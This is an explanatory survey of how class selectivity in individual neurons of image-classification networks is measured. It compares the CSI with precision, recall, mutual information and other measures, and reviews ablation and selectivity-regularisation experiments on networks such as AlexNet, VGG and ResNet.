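The CSI compares averages, so it can't show how much a neuron's responses to individual images from different classes overlap. Several other measures count images instead, and they often rank the same neurons very differently. These differences have led researchers to opposite conclusions about whether hidden layers contain "detectors" for particular objects.

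### Precision, recall and informedness

A neuron can serve as a simple test for a class: if its activation is above some threshold, the answer is yes. A yes for an image of the class is a hit, a yes for any other image is a false alarm, and a no for an image of the class is a miss. Two standard measures follow:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

Gale and colleagues measured precision on the 60 or 100 images that activate a neuron most. For the AlexNet neuron that prefers monarch butterflies, 59 of the top 60 are monarchs, a precision of 0.98. But their data contained 1,241 monarchs, so recall at this threshold is only 0.05.

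Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually adds false alarms. Recall at a fixed precision is the highest recall a neuron can reach at a chosen precision, such as 100% or 95%. At 100%, it is the share of the class that activates the neuron more than any image from any other class. A neuron that scores 1 at 100% precision separates its class perfectly, and some researchers call it a "grandmother cell", after a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. A single image can lower this score from 1 to 0. If a neuron's activation is 10 for 1,000 cats, 11 for one dog and 0 for everything else, its recall is 0 at 100% precision but 1 at 95% precision.

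Informedness is recall minus the share of other images for which the neuron's activation is above the threshold. Maximum informedness is the highest value over all classes and thresholds. It is 0 for a neuron that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect detector. Unlike precision, it doesn't depend on how common the class is. If a neuron's activation is above the threshold for 90% of cats and 10% of other images, its informedness is 0.8. Its precision is 0.9 if half the images are cats, but below 0.01 if only one image in 1,000 is a cat.

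### Coverage as a form of recall

Coverage is recall with the threshold at zero, so even the weakest activity counts as a hit. Neither measure accounts for false alarms, so researchers usually report recall together with precision.

Unit 131 in the VGG-16 network, one of the supposed bus detectors, has a coverage-weighted CSI of 0.75, but when it is active, the chance that the image shows a bus is only about 1.2%. Of the 100,000 test images, 300 showed buses. The unit was active for about 281 of these, but also for about 22,200 (22.3%) of the other images.

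A higher threshold doesn't help much. Only eight of the 100 images that activate the unit most are buses, so a threshold that keeps only those 100 gives a recall below 0.03. To reach a precision of 0.5 with the same coverage, the unit would have to respond to no more than 0.28% of non-bus images.

The weighted CSI is high because μ_rest averages the 22,200 false alarms over 99,700 images, most of which have an activation of zero. The false alarms have an average activation of 26, nearly half the average of 58 for the buses that activate the unit. There are so many false alarms that those with activations well above 26 can easily outnumber the buses.

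### The AlexNet comparison

Gale and colleagues compared these measures on AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly. They examined 233 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 in the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the second (fc7). They call the CSI "class-conditional mean activation selectivity", or CCMAS.

In fc7, 1,487 units, about two-thirds of those examined, had a CSI above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The table shows some of the units that scored highest on either measure, with precision based on the top 100 images.

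| Unit | CSI | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| fc7.31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc7.255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| fc6.1199 (the monarch neuron above) | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| conv5.78 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| conv5.0 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Unit fc7.255, which also prefers monarchs, scores well on both measures, but its recall at perfect precision is only 0.08. This means that at least one image of another class activates it more strongly than 92% of the monarch images do. No other hidden unit examined had a higher recall at perfect precision.

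Across units, the CSI correlated at 0.38 with precision, 0.14 with maximum informedness and 0.09 with recall at 95% precision. A researcher can therefore learn little from a neuron's CSI about how well it works as a detector.

Gale and colleagues also computed each unit's index for the class with its second-highest mean. In fc7 this averaged 0.83, compared with 0.85 for the preferred class. Unit fc7.0 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top 100 images was orangutans, at 14%. The formula for neurons that respond equally to k classes predicts high scores for more than one class.

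They also tested whether people could recognise what a unit responds to. For each of 3,299 units, a second network generated 100 images that activated the unit strongly, and volunteers judged whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the judges said yes for 59% of the output units, but for only 4% of the units in conv5 and 3% in fc6. Even for those few hidden units, what people saw matched the class identified by the CSI only 19% of the time in fc6 and never in conv5.

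### Are selective neurons object detectors?

Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors, and that the CSI and precision both overstate how selective units are. They concede that how selective a unit must be to count as an object detector is a matter of terminology, but argue that the term implies more than 8% recall at perfect precision.

Researchers who think of selectivity as a matter of degree could reply, among other things, that each class is rare. The AlexNet unit with the highest maximum informedness, 0.91, also prefers monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above its best threshold show something else, although an informedness of 0.91 allows at most about 98%. That share is still very high, mainly because only about one image in 580 shows a monarch. If half the images showed monarchs, the same unit with the same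 threshold would classify 95.5% of them correctly.

Recall at perfect precision may also be too strict. *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the comparison, applied the same measure to AlexNet's output neurons, which have to identify their classes, using only images that the network had classified correctly. Their average recall at perfect precision was only about 5% before the softmax, the final step that turns outputs into probabilities, and about 80% after it. The network classifies each image by comparing the output neurons' activations for that image, so the goldfinch neuron can do its job even if it is less active for some goldfinches than for some other birds.

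The most important reply is that a neuron that is useless as a detector on its own can still provide good evidence, because a network can combine many weak detectors. Suppose five neurons each respond to 93.7% of buses and 22.3% of other images, like unit 131, and their errors are independent. All five would be active for 72% of buses but only 0.06% of other images. In the test set of 100,000 images, they would all be active for about 217 buses and 55 other images, a precision of 0.80. The errors of real neurons are not fully independent, so the gain would be smaller.

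This defence gives up the claim that a high CSI identifies a detector. It also leaves open whether the network needs any particular neuron.

Perfectly selective neurons exist in other networks. Gale and colleagues point to small recurrent networks, which process items in sequence. These networks learned to hold several words in memory at once, and some neurons in them responded more to every example of one letter or word than to anything else. One explanation is that such neurons keep the items in memory from blending together, a problem that doesn't arise for a network that classifies one image at a time. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the small size of the recurrent networks could also explain the difference.

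### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the class:

I(class; activation) = H(class) − H(class | activation).

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With ten equally common classes, H(class) is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The second term is the average uncertainty about the class once the activation is known. If a neuron is active for five of the ten classes and silent for the rest, knowing its activation always leaves five possible classes, or 2.32 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information is therefore 3.32 − 2.32 = 1 bit.

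| Neuron's response to ten classes | CSI | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Active for one class | 1.00 | 0.47 bits |
| Equally active for two classes | 0.80 | 0.72 bits |
| Equally active for five classes | 0.38 | 1.00 bit |
| A distinct level for each class, from 1.0 to 1.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 bits |

The CSI and mutual information rank these neurons in opposite orders, and they can also change in opposite directions in real networks. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation, a method that keeps the average and spread of each neuron's inputs steady during training. Feature maps in the networks with batch normalisation had much lower CSIs but higher mutual information. A researcher who looked only at the CSI might conclude that batch normalisation makes neurons less informative about the class.

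Mutual information doesn't show which classes a neuron distinguishes or whether it responds to them with high or low activity. It is also harder to estimate than an average, because the researcher needs the distribution of activations within each class. With few images, estimates tend to be too high.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) introduces a selectivity score based on mutual information. For each concept, the paper ranks all neurons by how much information each one carries about that concept. A neuron's "surprisal" for the concept is −log(share of neurons that carry at least as much), and its selectivity is that surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals over all concepts. Suppose a neuron ranks first among 1,000 for one concept and 500th for nine others. Its surprisal is 6.9 for the first concept and 0.69 for each of the others, so its selectivity for the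 first is 0.53.

One study applied the score to TabPFN, a model for tabular data, with medical diagnosis codes as the concepts. The highest selectivity was 0.73, and the study found no grandmother cells. The neuron with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity was statistically significant in two of four prediction tasks. Because the score is based on ranks, some neuron always has the maximum surprisal for a concept, even if no neuron carries much information about it.

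### A different index with the same name

The "class selectivity index" in *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* depends on how many classes there are among the N images that activate a neuron most, usually 100:

γ = (N − M) / (N − 1).

M is the smallest number of classes that together account for a set share of the neuron's activation over those images. In the published results this share is 100%, so M is the number of different classes among the images. γ is 1 if all 100 images belong to one class and 0 if they belong to 100 different classes.

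In VGG-M, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, more than half the neurons in the fifth and last convolutional layer scored above 0.6, meaning their top 100 images came from fewer than about 40 classes. About 20% of the neurons had top images from fewer than 20 classes. In the third layer, only about 5% of neurons were quite selective, and the first layers had almost no class selectivity.

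At the 100% setting, the index depends on the number of classes among a neuron's top images but not on how the images are divided among those classes. A neuron whose top images include 61 ladybirds and one image from each of 39 other classes scores 0.61. So does a neuron whose top images come from 40 classes with two or three images each. The first neuron has a precision of 0.61 and the second has a precision of 0.03. The index is also of little use for datasets with few classes. CIFAR-10 has only ten, so M can't exceed ten and every neuron would score at least 0.91.

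### Selectivity for a single image

Wang and colleagues look for memorisation with UnitMem, which applies the CSI formula with each training image as its own class. μ_max is the neuron's highest activation for any image, and μ_rest is its average activation over all the other images. They use training images because a network could have memorised them. They average the activation for each image over ten altered copies, such as crops and colour changes, because the network saw similar copies in training.

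UnitMem was designed for self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, for example by producing similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. In a test of the measure, further training such a network on a single image raised the score of the neuron with the highest UnitMem in the chosen layer from 0.754 to 0.826, and that of a previously inactive neuron from 0 to 0.011.

A neuron can have a high UnitMem even if it responds to many images, since the formula for k classes applies here too. A neuron that responds equally to 50 of 5,000 images scores 0.98. To test whether high scores come from shared features, such as wheels, Wang and colleagues computed UnitMem on 1,000 images, nearly all of vehicles with wheels. Some neurons still scored highly, which rules out wheels as the explanation for those neurons. But other shared features could still produce high scores. For example,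 a neuron that responded equally to 50 red cars among the 1,000 images would score 0.91.

UnitMem, which measures a neuron's selectivity for single images, was also compared with the ordinary class index, computed on the same kind of training data, in two networks trained on CIFAR-100. In the self-supervised network, most neurons scored higher for single images than for classes. In the later layers of the network trained with labels, most scored higher for classes.

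The second result is surprising, because a neuron's highest activation for any image in a class is always at least as high as its average for that class. If there are 100 classes of equal size and both scores use the same non-negative activations, a neuron's class score can exceed its UnitMem by at most about 0.02. Any larger excess must have another cause, such as a different treatment of the altered copies.

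### Four measures of face selectivity

Neuroscientists have several ways to decide whether a cell or brain area is selective for faces. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four of them in a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects:

- The face-selectivity index compares average responses to faces and other images, with a cut-off of 0.3. On the CSI formula, a response twice as strong to faces gives 0.33.
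- D-prime divides the difference between the averages by the spread of the responses, with a cut-off of 0.65.
- The Wilcoxon test checks whether responses to faces rank higher than responses to the other categories (p < 0.001).
- The t-test method compares faces with each other category separately and requires a significant difference every time.

The measures were applied in five convolutional layers, both to single positions in a feature map and to whole feature maps. Up to 20% of single positions were face-selective by the face-selectivity index, compared with at most 3% by the other measures. For whole feature maps, d-prime gave the highest proportion, up to 35%. Averaging over a map's positions, as the CSI does, gave fewer selective maps than taking the maximum or the square root of the sum of squares.

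The measures probably differ at single positions because the index ignores the spread of responses. If a position responds strongly to a few faces and to little else, its average response to faces is many times its average response to non-faces, but its responses to faces vary so much that d-prime stays low.

Lado and Dobs then took 96 maps chosen by each measure and trained a simple classifier on their activations to tell 100 people apart. Accuracy was very similar for all four measures. The measures may find equally useful maps, or identity information may be so widespread that almost any 96 maps would work as well. Of the four, the face-selectivity index agreed best with a ranking of maps by the effect of removing them, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.29).

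### Sanity checks for neuron explanations

Researchers can also use a selectivity score to judge an explanation of a neuron, such as "responds to buses". In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures used for this purpose. They took the correct labels for each neuron's concept and corrupted them in two ways. The missing-labels test removes half of the labels at random, as if the explanation were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds as many random labels as there were correct ones, as if the explanation were too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases.

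The table shows how often the score fell by more than 0.001, averaged over eight sets of neurons from vision and language models. Oikarinen and colleagues define "precision" and "recall" the other way round from Gale and colleagues, so the table uses the definitions given earlier.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Difference between means | 59.8% | 99.3% |
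| F1 score, which combines precision and recall | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation between activation and label | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only five measures passed both tests: the F1 score, correlation and three others that also account for both misses and false alarms. In a second experiment, on neurons with known concepts, correlation best distinguished correct explanations from incorrect ones.

The difference between means is the numerator of the CSI, but they didn't test the full ratio. Its behaviour is easy to work out for a perfect neuron, with an activation of 1 for a share p of images that fit a concept and 0 for all others. Removing half the labels leaves μ_max at 1, and μ_rest becomes (p/2) / (1 − p/2), so

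CSI = 1 − p.

The score falls from 1 to 0.9 for one of ten equal classes, but only to 0.999 for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which is too small a drop to pass the test.

With the extra labels, half of the labelled images don't activate the neuron, so μ_max falls to 0.5, but the CSI remains 1 because μ_rest is still 0. Coverage weighting corrects this, because coverage falls to 0.5 and lowers the weighted score to 0.5. The weighting doesn't help with missing labels, because the neuron is active for every image that still has a label. The weighted CSI can therefore show that a description is too broad, but it barely changes when a description of a rare concept is too narrow.

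### Judging a neuron on several scales

A master's thesis from Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Harvard Medical School avoids relying on one measure. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, scores neurons on four scales from 0 to 1 and averages them:

- Selectivity is roughly the probability that a random image of the concept activates the neuron more than a random other image.
- Causal impact measures how much the network's output changes when the neuron's activation is set to zero or doubled.
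- Robustness measures how stable the neuron's average activation is when noise or other changes leave the concept recognisable.
- Human consistency is the share of images that strongly activate the neuron in which people recognise the concept.

Bocini applied the scales to ten neurons in CLIP, a network that learns to match images with text. All ten had a selectivity of at least 0.999, but their human consistency ranged from 0.20 for a "puppies" neuron to 0.87 for a "fire" neuron. Robustness ranged from 0.04 to 0.48 and causal impact from 0.08 to 0.31. Bocini chose neurons that were already known or suspected to be selective, so nearly identical selectivity scores were to be expected. The large differences on the other scales are more informative because they show that even extreme selectivity doesn't guarantee a concept that people recognise.

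There is little evidence that the combined score works better. Bocini reports that the average of the first three scales correlated at 0.33 with human consistency, which is not significant for ten neurons (p = 0.347). Bocini also reports a strong negative correlation (−0.76) between causal impact and robustness. The scores listed for the ten neurons give much weaker correlations, about 0.09 and 0.02. Reporting the four scores separately may be more useful, since an average can hide a very low score on one of them.

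### The measures side by side

| Measure | What raises it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| CSI | A high average for one class compared with the average of the rest | Overlap between individual images, low coverage, strong responses to a few other classes |
| Coverage-weighted CSI | The same, plus some activity for most of the preferred class | False alarms, the strength of the activity that counts towards coverage |
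| Precision among top images | One class dominating the strongest responses | Images of the class outside the top group |
| Recall at a fixed precision | Many images of the class ranking above nearly all others | Graded preferences, useful responses below the threshold |
| Maximum informedness | A threshold that most of the class exceeds and most other images don't | The number of false alarms when the class is rare |
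| Mutual information | Any difference in activation between classes | Which classes the neuron distinguishes |
| 2017 class selectivity index | Few different classes among the top images | How the top images are divided among those classes, all weaker responses |
| UnitMem | One training image with a much higher activation than the average | Whether dozens of other images have the same effect |
| D-prime | A large difference between averages and little spread | Rare but exclusive responses |
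| Correlation with the label | High activation for the class and low activation elsewhere | Differences between the classes outside the label |

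## What happens when selective neurons are removed

Researchers usually test whether a network relies on a neuron by ablating it, because activations alone can't show this. They fix the neuron's output at a constant, usually zero, and leave the other weights unchanged. Then they run the test images through the network again and compare the results with those of the intact network.

Removing one neuron shows what the network loses while every other neuron still works. This can mislead when two neurons do the same job. Suppose two identical neurons each add 3 to the "cat" output for a picture of a cat, nothing else contributes to that output, and the "dog" output is 2. Removing only one of the neurons leaves "cat" ahead by 3 to 2, so each seems useless, but removing both leaves "dog" ahead by 2 to 0.

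Cumulative ablation removes neurons one after another without putting any back, and records accuracy after each removal. It can reveal such pairs, but it measures the effect of removing a group, so it doesn't show how much each neuron contributed.

### Selectivity and overall performance

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues set single units to zero in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and measured how much the test loss rose. They compared this rise with each unit's CSI using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if they are opposite. The correlation was only 0.095 for the MNIST network. For the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing a more selective feature map tended to raise the loss less. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective maps did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

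Most of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came from the early layers. In later layers, selectivity and damage were unrelated.

Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information to check that this result didn't depend on the CSI. The results were a little less consistent, because mutual information had some relationship to damage in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network, but overall it also predicted damage poorly.

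A 2023 experiment with cumulative ablation found a clearer difference between layers. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* compared removing the most selective channels first with removing channels in random order in ten fully trained 50-layer ImageNet networks. Removing the selective channels first did less damage than random removal in the first three modules, although those channels mattered more early in training. It did more damage than random removal in the last module.

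### Accuracy class by class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how much removing a unit lowered accuracy on each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One AlexNet unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

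These losses barely show in overall accuracy, mainly because it averages over 365 scene classes. Each class had 200 test images, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 23 / 365, or 0.06 points. Some classes gained when a unit was removed, which offset part of the loss, but Zhou and colleagues describe these gains as slight and found no meaningful connection between the unit and the classes that gained.

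When there are many classes, removing a perfectly selective neuron can barely change overall accuracy, even if the network can't recognize that neuron's class without it. Setting a neuron to zero changes nothing for images on which it was already at zero. If it responds to only one class, its removal can therefore lower overall accuracy by at most 10 percentage points with ten equally sized classes, 0.27 points with 365, and 0.1 points with 1,000, as in ImageNet.

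Removing a single unit often caused a large loss in one class. In the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places, more than half the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 percentage points when removed, though none lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Looking only at the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some classes will do badly by chance. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units, which caused smaller worst-class losses than removing individual units.

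Removing units with higher selectivity tended to cause a larger loss in the worst-affected class but less damage to overall accuracy. The relationship between selectivity and worst-class loss may be weak. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

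Selectivity also imperfectly predicts which class loses the most accuracy when a unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for every class. It was right for 38% of units, far above chance with 365 classes.

The measurements of Morcos and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirm that the CSI poorly predicts damage to overall accuracy, but find that it gives some information about damage to single classes. The two groups disagree more about the implications. Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying them may mislead researchers. Zhou and colleagues consider it necessary to understand such units. The losses in single classes support studying them, but the CSI's weak correlation with overall damage is a reason not to assume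 that any particular selective unit matters.

### Classes that depend on a few units

A network's accuracy on a class can depend heavily on a small group of units. When Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten. Removing random units made almost no difference.

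Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did a similar experiment in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, using a VGG-16 network trained on Places. They tested how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer (512 in total) | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
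|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Bau and colleagues chose these units by how much damage removing each one caused on training images, not by their CSI. The experiment therefore shows that a few units can be vital to a class, but not that they could be found with a selectivity score. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which also appear in many other scenes. If the tree unit responded equally to 150 of the 365 classes and not at all to the rest, its CSI would be only 0.42.

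### Batch normalisation and dropout

How a network is trained affects how much it depends on single units. On CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with batch normalisation had less selective feature maps and were much more robust to cumulative ablation. Lower selectivity may have contributed to this robustness, but batch normalisation also changes networks in other ways.

Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. These networks lost little training accuracy until the share of removed units exceeded the dropout rate. Beyond that point, networks trained on random labels deteriorated much faster than those trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network needs only enough copies of its information to survive the dropout used in training.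 They did not test how dropout affects the CSI.

Zhou and colleagues found that both methods reduced the largest loss that removing a unit caused in any class. Applying 50% dropout to the last convolutional layer reduced these losses especially strongly in that layer, but it increased them in the layer before and lowered the network's accuracy by 2%.

### Deleting selective units in AlexNet

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, report that deleting selective units can improve classification. They removed units one at a time from the two 4,096-unit fully connected hidden layers of AlexNet and VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet.

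The improvement was small and applied only to some units. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, fc6, removing a unit usually did slight harm, with a median loss increase of 0.053%. In the more selective half of the layer, 597 units (about 29%) improved the overall loss when deleted. Deleting one of these units typically raised the loss for its preferred class and lowered it for the others. Zhou and colleagues also saw this trade-off between classes, though here it was tiny.

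| Layer | Correlation between CSI and damage |
|---|---|
| AlexNet fc6 | −0.43 |
| AlexNet fc7 | −0.09 |
| VGG-19 fc6 | −0.32 |
| VGG-19 fc7 | −0.10 |

In fc7, the layer just before the output, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to how much damage removing it caused. When Kanda and colleagues deleted many units at once, the networks that kept a mixture of more and less selective units classified best, so the result does not justify removing every selective unit.

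The choice of images also affects the result. Kanda and colleagues used only the five images in each class that the networks recognised best, so a unit that helps with difficult images could seem unnecessary. With only five images per class, a neuron can also get a high CSI by chance. Among 1,000 classes, a neuron that responds at random to 5% of images would typically get a CSI of about 0.85. Some of the units counted as selective may therefore just be rarely active.

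### Neurons that can replace one another

Redundancy could explain why a network can lose a selective neuron without harm. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) looked for redundancy using cumulative ablation in fully connected networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Their selectivity measure compares how often a neuron is active for one class with how often it is active overall.

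Across a whole network, selectivity was a poor guide to a neuron's importance, as Morcos and colleagues had found. Within single layers of ReLU networks, however, removing the more selective neurons generally did more damage. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two neurons in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them causes losses of 5 and 6 points, while two in a later layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them causes losses of 1 and 2 points. The more selective neuron in each layer is the more important one, even though the two most selective neurons overall are the least important.

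Simpson's paradox can't explain all the earlier results. Morcos and colleagues also analysed each layer separately, and Kanda and colleagues found negative correlations within single layers. Both groups removed units one at a time and used a different selectivity measure. The convolutional networks of Morcos and colleagues also used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues found less clear results in networks that used it.

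One layer of the CIFAR-10 network was redundant. Amjad and colleagues had to remove roughly the 250 most informative of its 500 neurons to destroy the network's ability to classify, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. Neurons can also be useful only in combination. If the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two neurons is active, the pair determines the answer, so both neurons could be indispensable even if each alone gives no information about it and has a CSI of 0.

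*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) concludes that neither selectivity nor the effect of ablation is enough to establish a neuron's importance. It compares maps of the neurons in small convolutional networks trained on three sets of simple images. The maps were coloured by activation, by CSI and by the damage that removing each neuron caused, and their patterns didn't match. This evidence is mostly visual, but the conclusion also has a logical basis. Removing a neuron may do no harm only because another neuron took over, and it may do harm because the neuron was part of an important path rather than important by itself.

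Single ablations can also miss redundancy in newer image classifiers. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) removed blocks, which are much larger components than neurons, from three sizes of the MambaVision network. Removing one block lowered ImageNet accuracy by an average of 0.11 to 0.34 points, depending on the size. Removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together.

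### Activations that don't normally occur

Ablation can also overstate a neuron's importance, because the layers after it may receive combinations of activations that no real image produces. The effect also depends on which constant replaces the neuron's activation. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues, fixing feature maps at their average activations did significantly more damage than setting them to zero.

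Kousar and Zia tested how much of the damage from removing a block comes from the disturbance itself. They replaced each block's output with its average, then made another change of the same size with its values shuffled between channels. In MambaVision, the two changes lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, so most of the small loss reflected where the disturbance occurred rather than what the block had computed. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, replacing the output with its average lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did.

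In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose a scale for how far an ablation moves a neuron's activation. They studied language models that judge statements true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one. On the scale, +1 means the activation is unchanged, 0 means it is halfway between its values for the two statements, and −1 means it has the value for the other statement. Below −1, the ablation has moved the activation past that value.

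Applying this scale to the class means of an image classifier gives a simple result. If a neuron starts at μ_max and the comparison value is μ_rest, setting it to zero is a dose of

−(μ_max + μ_rest) / (μ_max − μ_rest) = −1 / CSI.

The dose is −1 for a neuron with a CSI of 1, the same as replacing its response to a cat with its response to another class. The dose is −19 for the neuron that activates at 10 for cats and 9 for everything else. Zero ablation removes both the difference of 1 that identifies cats and the constant 9 that the next layer relies on. Unselective neurons may therefore look more important than their information about the class justifies, which could contribute to the negative correlations between CSI and damage.

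Researchers can avoid arbitrary constants by setting neurons to activations that the network produces for real inputs. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) gave noisy images to a network that reconstructs radar images, but restored some neurons to their activations for the clean versions. Restoring 36 neurons that responded selectively to the noise made reconstruction slightly worse. Restoring 64 other neurons recovered 44.1% of the lost quality, and 96.5% of this gain remained when the selective neurons stayed at their noisy values. The 36 neurons were selective for noise rather than for classes, but here too selectivity did not reliably predict which neurons mattered.

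### Could low coverage explain harmless selective neurons?

Some high-CSI neurons may be harmless to remove because they are rarely active. Zero ablation can't lower a class's accuracy by more than the share of its images that activate the neuron. The neuron that responds to only two cats in a hundred has a CSI of 1, but removing it can lower accuracy on cats by at most two percentage points. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, removing one unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, so that unit must have been active for at least half the waterfall images.

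Kanda and colleagues' results tentatively support this. In AlexNet's fc6, sparseness, which is high when a unit responds to few images, had a stronger negative correlation with damage (−0.51) than the CSI did (−0.43). But sparseness doesn't measure low coverage, because a unit can respond to few images and still cover its preferred class completely.

Amjad and colleagues came closer to a test by measuring the entropy of each neuron's on-off state. With ten equal classes, a neuron that responds to every cat and nothing else has an entropy of 0.47 bits, compared with 0.02 bits for the neuron that responds to two cats in a hundred. Within layers, removing high-entropy neurons tended to do more damage. However, a neuron active for every image has zero entropy despite its full coverage.

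Low coverage is a less likely explanation in convolutional networks whose averaged feature maps are almost always active, such as the ResNet18 that Leavitt and Morcos trained on Tiny ImageNet. None of these ablation studies compared damage with coverage directly, so the explanation is untested.

A direct test would remove neurons from one layer at a time and compare the drop in performance on each neuron's preferred class with its CSI and with the coverage-weighted version that Barsbey and colleagues introduced. If removing some high-CSI neurons is harmless because their coverage is low, those neurons should mostly have low weighted scores. If many of them have high coverage, redundancy is a more likely explanation, and removing them in groups should do much more damage than removing them one at a time.

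## What happens when networks are trained to be more or less selective

Ablation shows what a trained network loses without a particular neuron, but it can't show whether the network needed selective neurons at all, because training adjusted all the other weights with that neuron present. A network prevented from developing selective neurons might learn a different solution that works just as well. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by training whole networks to be more or less selective than usual.

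### The selectivity regulariser

They added a term for the average CSI to the usual cross-entropy loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × (average CSI).

Training minimises the loss, so a positive α rewards selectivity, a negative α penalises it, and α = 0 gives ordinary training. The size of α sets the weight of selectivity relative to accuracy. With α = −1, reducing the average CSI from 0.35 to 0.22 lowers the loss by 0.13, as much as an equal reduction in cross-entropy would. The selectivity term excludes the output layer, which has to be selective.

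During training, Leavitt and Morcos computed the index on each batch of images. Each batch had 4,096 images for Tiny ImageNet, or about 20 per class, and 256 for CIFAR-10, or about 26 per class. The class means were therefore rough, but they didn't depend on single images.

The formula for the index determines how this pressure affects a neuron. The index changes with the two means at the rates

∂CSI/∂μ_max = 2μ_rest / (μ_max + μ_rest)²

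∂CSI/∂μ_rest = −2μ_max / (μ_max + μ_rest)².

A small decrease in μ_rest raises the index r times as much as an equal increase in μ_max, where r = μ_max / μ_rest is the preference ratio. For a neuron with μ_max = 6.0 and μ_rest = 1.5, r is 4. A positive α therefore works mainly by suppressing responses to other classes, and this imbalance grows as the neuron becomes more selective.

### Accuracy at different levels of selectivity

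Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks with different random seeds for each value of α. The table shows some of the results.

| Network and dataset | α | Average CSI | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | −3 | 0.12 | About the same as with α = 0 |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 5 | – | About 25% |
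| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | −1 | 0.07 | Slightly lower than with α = 0 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | – | About 5% lower than with α = 0 |

In ResNet18, every tested value from −0.1 to −2.5 improved accuracy. Accuracy fell increasingly below that of ordinary training only when the average CSI dropped below about 0.10. On this dataset, ordinary training makes the network more selective than is best for accuracy.

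Lowering selectivity did not improve ResNet20's accuracy, but it did little harm. Reducing the network's average CSI from 0.22 to about 0.09 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it to about 0.01 lowered accuracy by about 2%. At a CSI of 0.01, a neuron responds only about 2% more strongly to its preferred class than to the others. In the VGG16-like network, cutting the average CSI to a tenth of its usual value lowered accuracy by about 1%.

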